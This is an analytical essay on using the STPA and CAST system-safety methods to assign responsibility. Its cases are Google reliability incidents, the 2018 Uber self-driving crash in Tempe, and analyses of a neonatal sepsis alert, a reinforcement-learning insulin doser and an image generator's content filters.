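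This is sensible for a map, but it gives up part of what STPA offers. Leveson and Thomas recommend the method largely because it is systematic, and nobody can say what is in the 80% that the engineers skipped. Ranking by cost also means a serious problem may stay unfixed because it is expensive to fix. Somebody then has to decide to accept the problem, much like granting a waiver at NASA, and Klein and Snover don't say who at Google makes that decision.

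Even a short analysis can show whether people agree on what their system is for. Snover says the most common problem his colleagues find is broken feedback, and the second most common is that nobody answers when they ask a team what the goal of its system is.

### Teaching engineers who don't build rockets

Holthaus, a technical writer who helps run Google's STPA training, is frank about how hard it was to spread the method. The training started in 2021 with a class of 40. The instructors used standard examples such as the Mars Polar Lander, which engineers said were interesting, but they couldn't see how the examples applied to pure software.

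The instructors then tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Seven people each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to help. Participants also found it hard to choose the right level of detail. A typical control structure for a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes, so most of the skill is deciding what to leave out.

Google next offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, based on a real Google system. It filled up within days, but only about half of those registered attended. Most attendees enjoyed it but never ran STPA on their own systems. Google has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials, and Holthaus describes work on recorded lessons with templates, so that engineers start analysing their own system while they learn.

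Because STPA is hard to teach, the figures for how long it takes are difficult to apply to new teams. Falzone and Treynor Sloss estimate that analyzing a very complex system takes some engineer-weeks, and the road analysis took less than one, but experienced people led that work. A few of them seem to hold much of Google's experience with the method. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one of them, Ruben Barroso, has applied STPA and CAST to dozens of critical systems over five years. A company new to STPA should expect its first analyses to take more than 27 hours.

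Google's public descriptions of its adoption vary. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call these methods the future of site reliability engineering, while Google's overview page says only that the company is "exploring" STAMP. Thomas and colleagues say the second edition of Google's book on site reliability engineering will have a chapter on STPA and CAST.

### The misnamed cities

Google has also used CAST to reanalyze incidents it had already investigated in the usual way. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) describes one from Google Maps. Google imported a US Census dataset of city names, which passed its checks even though the names were wrong in six of the 50 states. Google learned of the mistake from users, one of whom asked on Reddit why the map showed the word "balance" next to some names.

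The ordinary investigation found two root causes: the tools for evaluating the data were inadequate, and people had checked a poor sample of states. It also noted that the repair had gone badly because an automated rollback to the old data had conflicted with fixes people were making by hand. The resulting plan was to improve the tools and the evaluation.

The analysts used CAST to find out why each group's actions had made sense to it at the time. The program managers who decided to import the data assumed that the Census had produced it the same way for every state. They had never imported a Census dataset with city information before, and they didn't know that the tool's default checks were wrong for that kind of data. They had also received only cursory feedback about earlier imports that broke the company's policies. The evaluators had no check for misnamed cities, so they got no warning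 of the problem.

The analysis of the repair is the most useful part for identifying responsibilities. The engineers expected the rollback to be slow and the program managers to make quick fixes by hand. Both groups could change the map, and it wasn't clear whose job the repair was. The factors Barroso lists include changes in the teams over time and "diffusion of responsibilities", the danger that Leveson and Thomas warn of. In a similar case that Google's trainers use as an exercise, developers and reliability engineers share on-call duty and each group expects the other to handle the alerts.

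Barroso's new plan covered incident response as well as tools and evaluation. He concludes that Google learned far more from CAST than from the root cause analysis. The comparison isn't quite fair, since he could build on the earlier investigation, which had already recorded the conflicting fixes. But that investigation treated the conflict as something that went wrong on the day, and its plan didn't address the problem. Using CAST, Barroso traced the conflict to an unclear division of work, which a manager can fix. His plan, as he presents it, lists areas for improvement but doesn't assign a person or a deadline to any of them.

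### Who fixes what the analysts find

The Google case that comes closest to explicitly assigning duties has little to do with outages. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, applied the method to a staff programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took about 50 hours in total. They used STPA to check the programme's RACI chart, a common management tool recording who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. Such a chart separates doing a task from answering for it, which a list of STPA responsibilities does not. The two methods therefore complement each other, since STPA can show that a duty is missing or that its holder lacks the means to carry it out, and the chart assigns the duty to a named person.

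In this case, the company's divisions participated unevenly. The proposed remedies were stronger support from leaders and better status updates from the programme team. Ram and Holthaus report faster onboarding and more support from executives, but give no figures.

For software, Klein and colleagues place the fixes outside STPA, in a fifth step called "engineering". Engineers plot possible fixes on a chart by effort and impact, which separates quick wins from big projects and thankless tasks. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that their analyses of some of Google's most complex systems revealed hundreds of scenarios. Teams addressed these with quick patches and with larger projects that went through the company's regular planning.

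Using the regular planning process is probably the best thing Google did to turn findings into duties. A task in a team's plan has an owner and a manager who will ask about it, but it competes with everything else the team wants to do. Neither Falzone and Treynor Sloss nor Klein and colleagues report how many fixes engineers completed, how long the fixes took, or how many scenarios the company chose to accept. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says his team has prevented major incidents but doesn't say how many.

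Some evidence suggests that findings didn't always lead to fixes in time. Thomas and colleagues report that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws led to a major outage. They present this as proof that the method finds real problems, and it is good proof, much better than a retrospective analysis. But the outages still happened, perhaps because a few weeks was too short for a redesign, or because nobody had acted on the finding yet.

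### Would this work on a learned model?

According to Holthaus, one argument that engineers found convincing was that STPA narrows the search for problems from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. He writes that the scenarios "literally point to the lines of code responsible". The road-closure flaw was one such problem, caused by a rule somebody had chosen for comparing lists. Other people could read the rule and see why it would fail, and the developers could replace it.

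A learned model has no such line to replace, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights set during training. Engineers who find it doing something unsafe in some context can retrain it or block some of its outputs, but retraining may change its behaviour elsewhere, so they have to test it again. If they rent the model from another company, they may not be able to retrain it. Mylius treats the inner workings of models as a separate field of research and argues that STPA is useful for analysing the larger system in which a company uses the model.

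The quota case suggests that engineers can do much to make an AI system safer without understanding its model. Suppose Google replaced the rightsizer's formula with a learned model that predicted how much quota each service would need. The safety requirement would stay the same. Engineers could still delay each cut and send a warning to a named person, and ordinary code could block any cut below what the service was using. That code would need its own measurement of usage, because a check that relied on the same faulty figure as the rightsizer would have allowed the 2021 cut.

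It works because engineers can measure usage. If the model answered medical questions instead, they would have to decide which answers were dangerous and find a way to detect them before surrounding code could block them. They would also face Snover's question about the goal of the system, which is harder to answer for a model that people use for thousands of different things than for a program that adjusts quotas. City names are harder to check than usage but easier than medical answers. A program could look up each city's correct name, but Google hadn't written that check, so users did the checking.

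## The Uber crash in Tempe, and whether systemic explanations excuse anyone

Google's users ended up checking the city names because no program did. Uber's self-driving test cars also relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but Uber had hired and trained that person for the job. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable.

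Investigators found failings by the driver, the company, the state and the federal regulator. STAMP encourages this kind of explanation, which raises the worry that if everybody contributed to a death, perhaps nobody in particular has to answer for it.

### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, which was still in development.

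Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then reclassified her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement. It predicted either that she would stay still or, if the label lasted long enough, that she would travel along the next lane like ordinary traffic, and neither prediction put her in front of the car.

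The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait for one second, a feature the company called action suppression, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. The driver got no alert when the wait began. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, it couldn't, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

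Much of this was the system working as designed, as with the chemical reactor whose software froze every setting. The software's process model of what was in the road was wrong, and Uber's engineers had decided that the software should not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

While the car was moving, the driver spent about a third of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It was dark, but the road was lit. When police recreated the scene a few nights later, an officer at the wheel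 could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

### The decisions that came first

Uber used to put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it introduced a simpler tablet and cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining driver had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the car who might object to the driver using a phone.

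Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but in independent tests with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

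Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its drivers for this with motorised dummies, and drivers said they met such pedestrians routinely. Yet the software did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

Uber also knew that some of its drivers used their phones. It had cameras pointed at the drivers, and between April 2017 and February 2018 managers caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule. They fired nine and retrained nine. But managers seldom looked at the video unless somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at the video of the driver in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

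The self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had those duties, but had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB did not draw a control structure, but its findings are enough to fill one in.

| Controller | Responsibility | How the controller fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated driving system | Detect people in the road and avoid them | Never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian; waited a second, then planned only a gentle slowdown |
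| Safety driver | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Looked down for about five of the last six seconds |
| Uber's supervisors in Tempe | Make sure drivers follow the rules | Rarely checked the video |
| Uber's managers and engineers | Assess the risks of testing and provide backups | Removed the second operator; switched off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it |
| State of Arizona | Regulate how vehicles operate on its roads | Required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car |
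| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Set safety standards for vehicles | Had no standards for automated driving; invited safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them |

The last two rows leave a gap. The federal agency traditionally oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers, but neither is clearly responsible when a computer drives and a person supervises it.

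The driver's responsibility comes closest to a duty someone could own. She was one person who could see the road and brake or steer at any moment, and a camera recorded whether she was watching. She had also trained for the job, although Uber didn't have drivers individually acknowledge the phone policy until after the crash. The duties were much vaguer for the people above her, who all had more say over how Uber ran its tests. The company had no written plan that specified which department or person had to assess the risk of cutting the crew to one.

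It was also a duty that people are bad at. The NTSB reviewed research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely goes wrong, and concluded that humans are very poor at watching automation for failures. They get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. This is a weakness in the yardstick of the ownable duty, because a duty can meet it even if an ordinary person can't do the job for hours at a time.

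### Eight methods applied to one crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash to see which would suit a proposed British agency for investigating road collisions. One of the methods was CAST, which they call STAMP-CAST.

| Method | What it found |
| --- | --- |
| AcciMap (maps decisions and events at each level of a system) | 39 decisions, actions and events, and 19 actors who could have influenced them |
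| STAMP-CAST | Failures at every level, mainly of control rather than feedback |
| HFACS (sorts human errors and their background into categories) | No process for spotting risky behaviour in the tests; one driver with too many tasks; a pedestrian and a driver who each made errors |
| Fault tree | Three immediate causes that all had to be present: where Herzberg crossed, no emergency braking, and a driver who reacted too late |
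| Bow-tie (threats on one side, consequences on the other) | Six threats, each with a safeguard that didn't work |
| STEP (a timeline for each participant) | The order of events, from the car leaving the garage to the driver's emergency call |
| FRAM (looks at how normal variations combine) | 7 of 13 functions did not go as expected |
| EAST (networks of tasks, information and people) | Problems at 9 of 16 points in the task network, 8 of 26 in the information network and 5 of 19 in the social network |

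An investigator with only the fault tree would learn that Uber's engineers had disabled the emergency braking, but not that Arizona let them test without a permit. Stanton and colleagues judged that only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level up to government. They recommended AcciMap overall, partly because it is easier to use. However, they did the rating themselves, and they admit it is unsurprising that AcciMap met some of their criteria well, since those criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, who created AcciMap.

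Their CAST analysis starts at the international level, where Volvo had let Uber disable the braking and no standards existed for safe vehicle automation. Neither the federal nor the state government had rules for assessing the risks of such tests. The brick path that local authorities had built across the median looked like a crossing, and they relied on small signs to tell people not to use it. After the crash, the city replaced the path with rocks. Uber's training did not stop drivers from using phones, and nothing stopped its engineers from disabling Volvo's braking system.

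The finding that the failures were mainly of control has not held up well. Stanton and colleagues worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, before the full investigation was published. The later evidence shows many gaps in feedback. Supervisors had video they didn't watch, the driver got no alert when the software registered an emergency, and the software discarded the positions that would have shown Herzberg was walking across the road.

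Their written account of the crash also covers only half of CAST. It lists flaws at each level but barely explains why the managers thought their decisions were reasonable. The missing half matters more for judging responsibility, because "Uber's training was inadequate" could be true of a company that had never heard of a driver using a phone or of one that had just fired nine drivers for doing so.

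### Separating the task from the cause and the blame

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility means having a task or duty, much as in STPA. The others are causal responsibility (having helped bring something about), legal responsibility (liability to pay or be punished) and moral responsibility (deserving praise or blame).

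Every statement in their models has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and specifies the kind of responsibility. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. The analysts first draw a diagram of who had which task. They then use a list of prompts to check whether each task was missing, late, only partly done, given to the wrong actor, given to two actors at once, or given to someone who already had too much to do.

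Two models represent the Tempe case, one before the crash and one after it. In the first, the driving system's task is to warn about collisions and the safety driver's task is to watch for them. In the second, the warning is marked "late", and the system is only causally responsible for it, because software can't be morally responsible or liable. The driver is morally accountable for insufficient monitoring and criminally liable for endangerment. She is blamed for the outcome even though the late warning made her job harder.

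Ryan and colleagues also list legal duties, which a control structure normally leaves out. The driver had a legal duty. They record that each of Uber's four failings (poor monitoring of drivers, poor risk analysis, the disabled braking and a weak safety culture) contributed to the crash, but that Uber had no known legal duty in any of these areas and no court has tested its liability. Listing legal duties is probably the most useful thing the model adds, since it shows that a controller can have an important safety task that no law requires it to do.

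Their method also covers the people who build a system, whom an analyst can easily leave out of a diagram of the system in operation. In a second example, they tried to anticipate problems with their own AI tool, which predicts complications of diabetes. Many of the fixes they proposed for wrong or unclear predictions gave the doctor extra tasks, such as discussing the result with the patient or relying on clinical expertise. They noticed that this could make the doctor a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistakes. It is better to notice this during the analysis than at a trial, but the example also shows how easily analysts can assign extra responsibilities to whoever is nearest the patient.

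The moral judgments in the models are less convincing. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber's group morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because the poor analysis may not have been voluntary. The group feared for its survival, and its staff felt unable to speak up about safety. This might excuse an engineer who kept quiet, but it is hard to see how it excuses the organisation that put the engineer under pressure. Ryan and colleagues concede that such judgments may be highly subjective and that they still need criteria for making them.

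### Does explaining an action excuse it?

Investigators who use CAST ask why each action made sense to the person who took it, and the method's guidance warns them against looking for someone to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, states the assumption behind this approach. A system's operators and managers should generally be presumed to have tried to avoid failure and made the best judgments they could with the information they had.

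That assumption is good for a tired operator in front of a confusing display, but more doubtful for managers. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that the risks behind famous disasters were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons. Somebody who knows about a risk and does nothing has not obviously made the best judgment possible. They also write that "business pressure caused Boeing" to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX, an airliner that later had a series of fatal crashes. Executives decide how to respond to business pressure, but that sentence names the pressure as the cause and doesn't mention the executives.

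Critics of systemic explanations worry that if everyone contributed, the people who made the important decisions appear as only a few contributors among dozens. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a version of this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for it. As Ryan and colleagues summarise his view, some people then unfairly escape blame and others unfairly receive it.

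Defenders reply that a search for operator error excuses far more people. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon say their approach to the Tempe crash has the merit of shifting attention away from the driver and the pedestrian. The driver was looking at her phone, but an investigator who stopped there would have had no reason to ask who had removed the second operator. A control structure includes managers and regulators, so the investigator has to find out what they did.

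The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. But it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. In its Senate testimony about the crash, the NTSB said that most road deaths can be "directly linked to human error". That may well be right, but a regulator can't tell from it what to change.

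The defenders have the stronger argument, though I wouldn't say they are completely right, because both sides tend to treat an explanation as an excuse.

An explanation excuses someone only if it shows that they could not reasonably have known better or acted otherwise. Showing that their action made sense to them is not enough, since most bad decisions make sense to the people who make them.

CAST investigators collect the facts needed to judge an excuse, including what each controller knew, what they could have done and what pressure they were under. The driver knew the rule about phones, could see the road and could have stopped the car. Complacency explains a wandering gaze fairly well, but it's a weaker excuse for streaming a show throughout the drive. The NTSB called her distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. Uber's managers knew that drivers broke the phone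 rule and had video they could have used to check. They took away the colleague who might have noticed so that they could run more cars, which explains their decision but doesn't make it more excusable.

The critics are still right that a list of 39 decisions and events doesn't show which ones mattered most, though an investigator can often find out by asking what would have happened without each of them, as Volvo did with its simulations. They are also right that naming Uber doesn't identify a responsible person. Ryan and colleagues treat the company as a single institution because the public material doesn't identify the individuals, so even a model built to clarify responsibility can't show who approved the one-person crew.

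Investigators have reason to avoid assigning blame, since people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. The US therefore separates safety investigations from decisions about fault. The NTSB does not assign fault, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. This is sensible as long as someone else does decide who was at fault.

### What the courts decided

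The driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, was the only person the courts held responsible for the Tempe crash. Prosecutors had said in 2019 that Uber's self-driving group was not criminally liable, and the group settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test who is liable when an AI system is involved in a death.

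The systemic explanation neither cleared the driver nor brought any manager to court, which is awkward for both sides of the argument. One case can't show how much such explanations influence prosecutors, but the result matches how the law assigned duties. Arizona law prohibited drivers from watching videos at the wheel and required them to take care to avoid pedestrians. Ryan and colleagues found no comparable rule requiring a company to keep a second operator, watch its own video or leave the emergency braking on.

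If so, the way to make managers answerable is to give them specific duties before an accident, and some of the changes after the crash did this. Uber set up a separate safety department led by someone experienced in safety management, put a second operator back in each car, and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also found a way to keep Volvo's braking on. Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing, published guidance asking companies to explain how they will deal with inattentive operators. Applying for a permit there was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had done so by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests but had not changed its requirements, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

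## A sepsis alert, an insulin pump and an image generator

Uber adopted most of its specific safety duties after someone had died. Engineers can use STPA to find such duties earlier, while they can still change the design. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024; since revised) applies STPA to three machine-learning systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses for diabetic patients, and a text-to-image tool that a filmmaker uses for storyboards. It concludes that STPA suits such systems with a few adaptations, and that it creates "traceable accountability chains" between a harm and the people who can reduce it. The second claim is bold, since Leveson says only that feedback implements accountability "at least partly".

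### Nine diagrams and a guideline

Shalaleh Rismani, an engineer at McGill University, led the analysis of all three systems. The co-authors reviewed the results, and Rismani checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The analysts knew much more about some systems than others.

| System | Sources of information | Stage of the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis alert (a linear regression model, the Netherlands) | Published articles; conversations with two experts who helped build it; comments from two advisers | Running at a hospital in "shadow mode", so doctors don't use its output |
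| Insulin doser (reinforcement learning, Canada) | Regular meetings from February to August 2023 with two experts in reinforcement learning, one of whom develops such algorithms for insulin | Research only |
| Image generator | Interviews with 8 people who had developed, evaluated or released such models; workshops with 15 artists; published material | An illustrative set-up, not a particular company's product |

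The analysts drew three boundaries for each system and a control diagram for each boundary, for a total of nine diagrams. For the sepsis alert, the boundaries enclosed data preparation, model development, and clinical use. They drew the boundaries around these activities rather than the model itself because developers choose the data and the design but have much less control over what a model learns from them.

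The analyses also covered a wide range of losses. The sepsis list includes the death or injury of a baby, as well as wasted time, damage to a doctor's credibility and loss of the patient's privacy. The image generator list includes loss of creativity and diversity. STPA already allowed such losses, but a constraint against lost creativity is much harder to write than one against open train doors.

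Rismani and colleagues drew on this experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. It keeps the four steps of STPA and recommends listing no more than ten losses, starting with two to six hazards, and including only four or five control actions in the first diagram. Its running example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In one unsafe control action, a judge enters incorrect information. This could happen because the program returns a score without any feedback on the quality of the data.

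Four graduate students tested an early draft of PHASE, and their comments helped make the language clearer. The team also taught PHASE at workshops. Rismani and colleagues report no comparison with the ordinary STPA handbook and no trial by engineers working on their own product, so the pilot is evidence that beginners can follow the guideline, but of little else.

### How a misdiagnosis leads back to the data

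Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that begins after a baby's first week. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and a blood culture often confirms it only when the disease is well advanced. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, even though these have side effects. In *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023) used past patients' records to build a model that would help doctors detect sepsis sooner in very premature babies.

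Suppose a baby comes to harm because the doctor diagnosed sepsis too late. The analysis identifies at least three places to look for the cause, although the doctor is the obvious person to ask.

| Stage | Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The team that prepares the training data | Includes information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis | The team didn't ask doctors what the records mean |
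| Model | The data scientist | Tunes the model for overall accuracy at the expense of early detection | Doctors' advice came too late or not at all |
| Use | The physician | Orders the blood test too late | After many false alarms, the physician ignores a real one |

The data error is the least obvious. For example, a hospital record might show that a doctor ordered a test. A model that learns from such entries can do well on old records by detecting that a doctor was worried, but it will be useless for its purpose of warning doctors before they start to worry. A doctor at the bedside cannot see this. Without the first two diagrams, an investigator might well have traced the failure only as far as the doctor, who would then have become the "liability sink" that Ryan and colleagues describe.

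The analysis doesn't show which of these errors harmed a particular baby. To find out, the hospital would have to keep the training data, the model version and a log of the model's alarms, and someone would have to be responsible for keeping them.

The data diagram also has a gap like the one the MIT team found at NASA. One of its hazards is a training set that breaks privacy rules, and one possible cause is poor anonymisation by the hospital. But the analysts left out the people who make sure that researchers follow those rules, as they acknowledge. The diagram also shows the data collection and data processing teams as separate controllers, though in this project they were the same people. A hospital that wanted one team to check the other's work would need different people on each.

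Doctors are absent from the data diagram as well, and in the model diagram a doctor only exchanges advice with the data scientist. This exchange is drawn with horizontal arrows, which in PHASE carry information but don't constrain anyone. The data scientist can ignore the doctor, or ask too late, without violating anything in the diagram. If the hospital wants a doctor to approve the choice of features before training starts, it has to give the doctor that authority and show it as a downward arrow.

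### When an alert becomes mandatory

For the clinical stage, the analysts drew two versions of the diagram for the same software. In one, physicians may use the alert or ignore it. The physician is at the top and has two control actions, which are to order a blood culture from the laboratory and to diagnose and treat the baby. The alarm is feedback. In the other, physicians have to use the alert. The alert system is above the physician, and its alarm becomes a third control action because it constrains what the physician does.

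Parts of a control structure have always been able to play two roles, as a flight crew does, but here the alert and the physician swap roles when a hospital changes a rule. Rismani and colleagues therefore advise analysts to treat the roles of AI components as dependent on context.

Whether the alert is optional or mandatory affects who holds which duty, though a missed alarm can harm the baby under either rule. If the alert is optional, a missed alarm is part of a loss scenario and helps to explain why the physician failed in the duty to order the test. If the alert is mandatory, the missed alarm is itself an unsafe control action. The analysts list four such failures: no alarm when the risk is high, a false alarm, a late alarm, and too many alarms. Each would normally lead to a requirement for the alert system, and a person has to be responsible for meeting that requirement because software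 can't be.

The diagram doesn't include that person. It contains the alert system, the physician, the laboratory and the patient. Hospital management is on the list of stakeholders but not in the diagram, even though it would presumably make the alert mandatory. So the mandatory version has a program at the top. A better diagram would put the hospital above both the alert system and the physician, with one control action that requires physicians to use the alert and another that sets the alarm threshold or switches the system off. Someone in the hospital could then be responsible for keeping the alert fit for its authority over physicians.

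"Mandatory" also needs a definition. A hospital might require physicians to read each alarm, respond to it in writing, or order a blood culture every time. Rismani and colleagues sometimes describe physicians who must use the warning and sometimes users who must follow a system's output. Only a requirement to follow the output takes the decision away from the physician. Physicians may also come to defer to an optional alert, as caseworkers can with a benefits tool.

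### Who answers for an insulin dose?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and gradually learns which ones to prefer. Some diabetic patients already have an artificial pancreas, which combines a glucose monitor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that doesn't learn. Researchers hope an agent could adapt the insulin dose to each patient. This might particularly help people with several illnesses and people from minorities, because clinical trials often leave them out and standard doses may suit them less well.

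*On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) points out that dosing is hard to learn because a drug takes time to act and then keeps acting, for periods that differ from patient to patient. Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If two patients have the same glucose reading but one of them had a dose half an hour ago, they need different amounts of insulin. An agent that goes only by the reading can't distinguish them, and may give the recently dosed patient more insulin while the last dose is still working. This can happen even when every part of the device works properly, because the agent's process model leaves out the earlier dose. Basu and colleagues propose a way for existing algorithms to account for the lasting effect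 of a dose, but they don't solve the problem of the delay before it acts.

The loss in this case is injury to the patient. The hazard is that the artificial pancreas gives more insulin than the patient needs, and the unsafe control action is that the agent sets too large a dose. One loss scenario is a badly designed reward, which might favour a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in the working device, and the controllers that take them are the agent, the pump and the glucose monitor.

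They call the patient a controller too, but add that the patient doesn't control anything. The patient supplies glucose readings and receives insulin, but gives no other feedback to the agent or the pump. In the handbook's braking example, the flight crew is responsible for switching off a faulty unit. Nobody in the insulin diagram has a similar responsibility. A real pump would surely have a stop button, but its designers wouldn't learn from this diagram that it needs one.

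The other two diagrams include people. The developer has plenty of authority over how the agent learns, choosing its reward, the simulated patients it trains on, the information it receives, and when to test it. The developer gets advice from a doctor but no reports from patients who use the device, so the developer could be responsible for testing the agent before release, but not for noticing harm afterwards.

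The physician decides whether to prescribe the device and presumably whether the patient should stay on it. But one of the hazards is that the physician can't monitor the patient's condition, and would then be responsible for these decisions without any feedback. The caregiver can see the patient and step in, but may misread the device's alerts. A caregiver is often a relative, and it would be unfair to make a relative the main protection against a faulty algorithm.

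The company that makes the device is the obvious candidate to hold this responsibility. It could set a maximum dose in ordinary code outside the agent, much as Google could block any quota cut below current use. It could also collect data from every pump and withdraw the agent if doses began to go wrong. The analysts list the device's developer, the sensor's maker and the medical regulator as stakeholders, but neither the sensor's maker nor the regulator is a controller in any of the three insulin diagrams. This is understandable, since they were testing whether STPA could handle reinforcement learning and no such product existed. But they assign the dose to the agent without saying which person or company is accountable for it.

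The analysis also has a small error in how it classifies the sensor's work. It lists "monitor glucose level" as a control action, directed at the patient in one list and at the agent in another. In STPA, a measurement is feedback, and treating it as a control action implies that the sensor has authority over the patient or the agent. A wrong reading belongs in a loss scenario, as a reason the agent set a bad dose.

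### The image generator's first analysis

The image generator case began as a separate study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied both STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to the development and use of text-to-image models. Most of the team worked at Google Research. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of six analyses, one with each method for each of three stages.

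In FMEA, the analyst goes through a process step by step and asks how each step could fail. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to measure how urgent it is. One step in preparing the training data is to filter out sensitive material. Having no filter, because nobody asked for one, scored 10, 4 and 2, which gives 80. A filter with a wrongly set threshold, which let some sensitive data through, came out almost four times as urgent, at 315, mainly because this failure was more likely (7) and harder to detect (5).

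Such a ranking is useful, and STPA doesn't provide one. But the FMEA followed the steps of data processing, so it didn't cover one team telling another what to filter. With STPA, the analysts also found that the responsible machine-learning team, which decides what the data should and shouldn't contain, might give its requirements to the product team too late. They linked this delay to all three of their hazards: poor-quality images and captions, harmful content, and a training set that represents too few kinds of people.

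Both methods revealed a problem that the analysts had not seen discussed before. Developers often filter out text that isn't English, and such a filter may also remove new English words or words that only some social groups use. A model trained on the remaining data could be less useful to artists from those groups. Analysts would not find this harm by looking for broken parts, because the filter may work roughly as its designers intended.

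### Nobody's filter, and an analyst with no time

The imagined product has one filter for prompts and another for finished images. Each filter is a classifier with a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more of the harmful images but also more of the harmless ones, and a more lenient threshold blocks fewer of both, so whoever sets it decides which kind of mistake the company would rather make.

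In one chain, a team reuses the threshold from an earlier product without checking that it suits the new one, which leads to an unsafe image and then to damage to the company's reputation. The reasons Rismani and colleagues give for this include too little time, too little technical knowledge, and "unclear ownership of filter configurations". The last is probably the most useful finding in the image case, because a manager can fix it quickly by naming an owner.

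The analysis is also unclear about who owns the threshold. In the main text of *From Silos to Systems*, model developers choose it. In the supplement, the product team fails to implement a suitable one in one passage, and the responsible machine-learning team fails to update it in another. These could be three separate jobs, but then each needs someone assigned to it, and those people need to know about one another. Otherwise each may leave the threshold to the others, as with the alerts in the Google trainers' exercise.

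The filter's owner would also need a numerical target. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring What Matters* that many measures in AI ethics lack guidance on setting meaningful thresholds and have little connection to where people experience harm. Until the company decides how many harmful images and how many refusals of harmless prompts it will tolerate, an auditor can't judge whether the owner has done the job.

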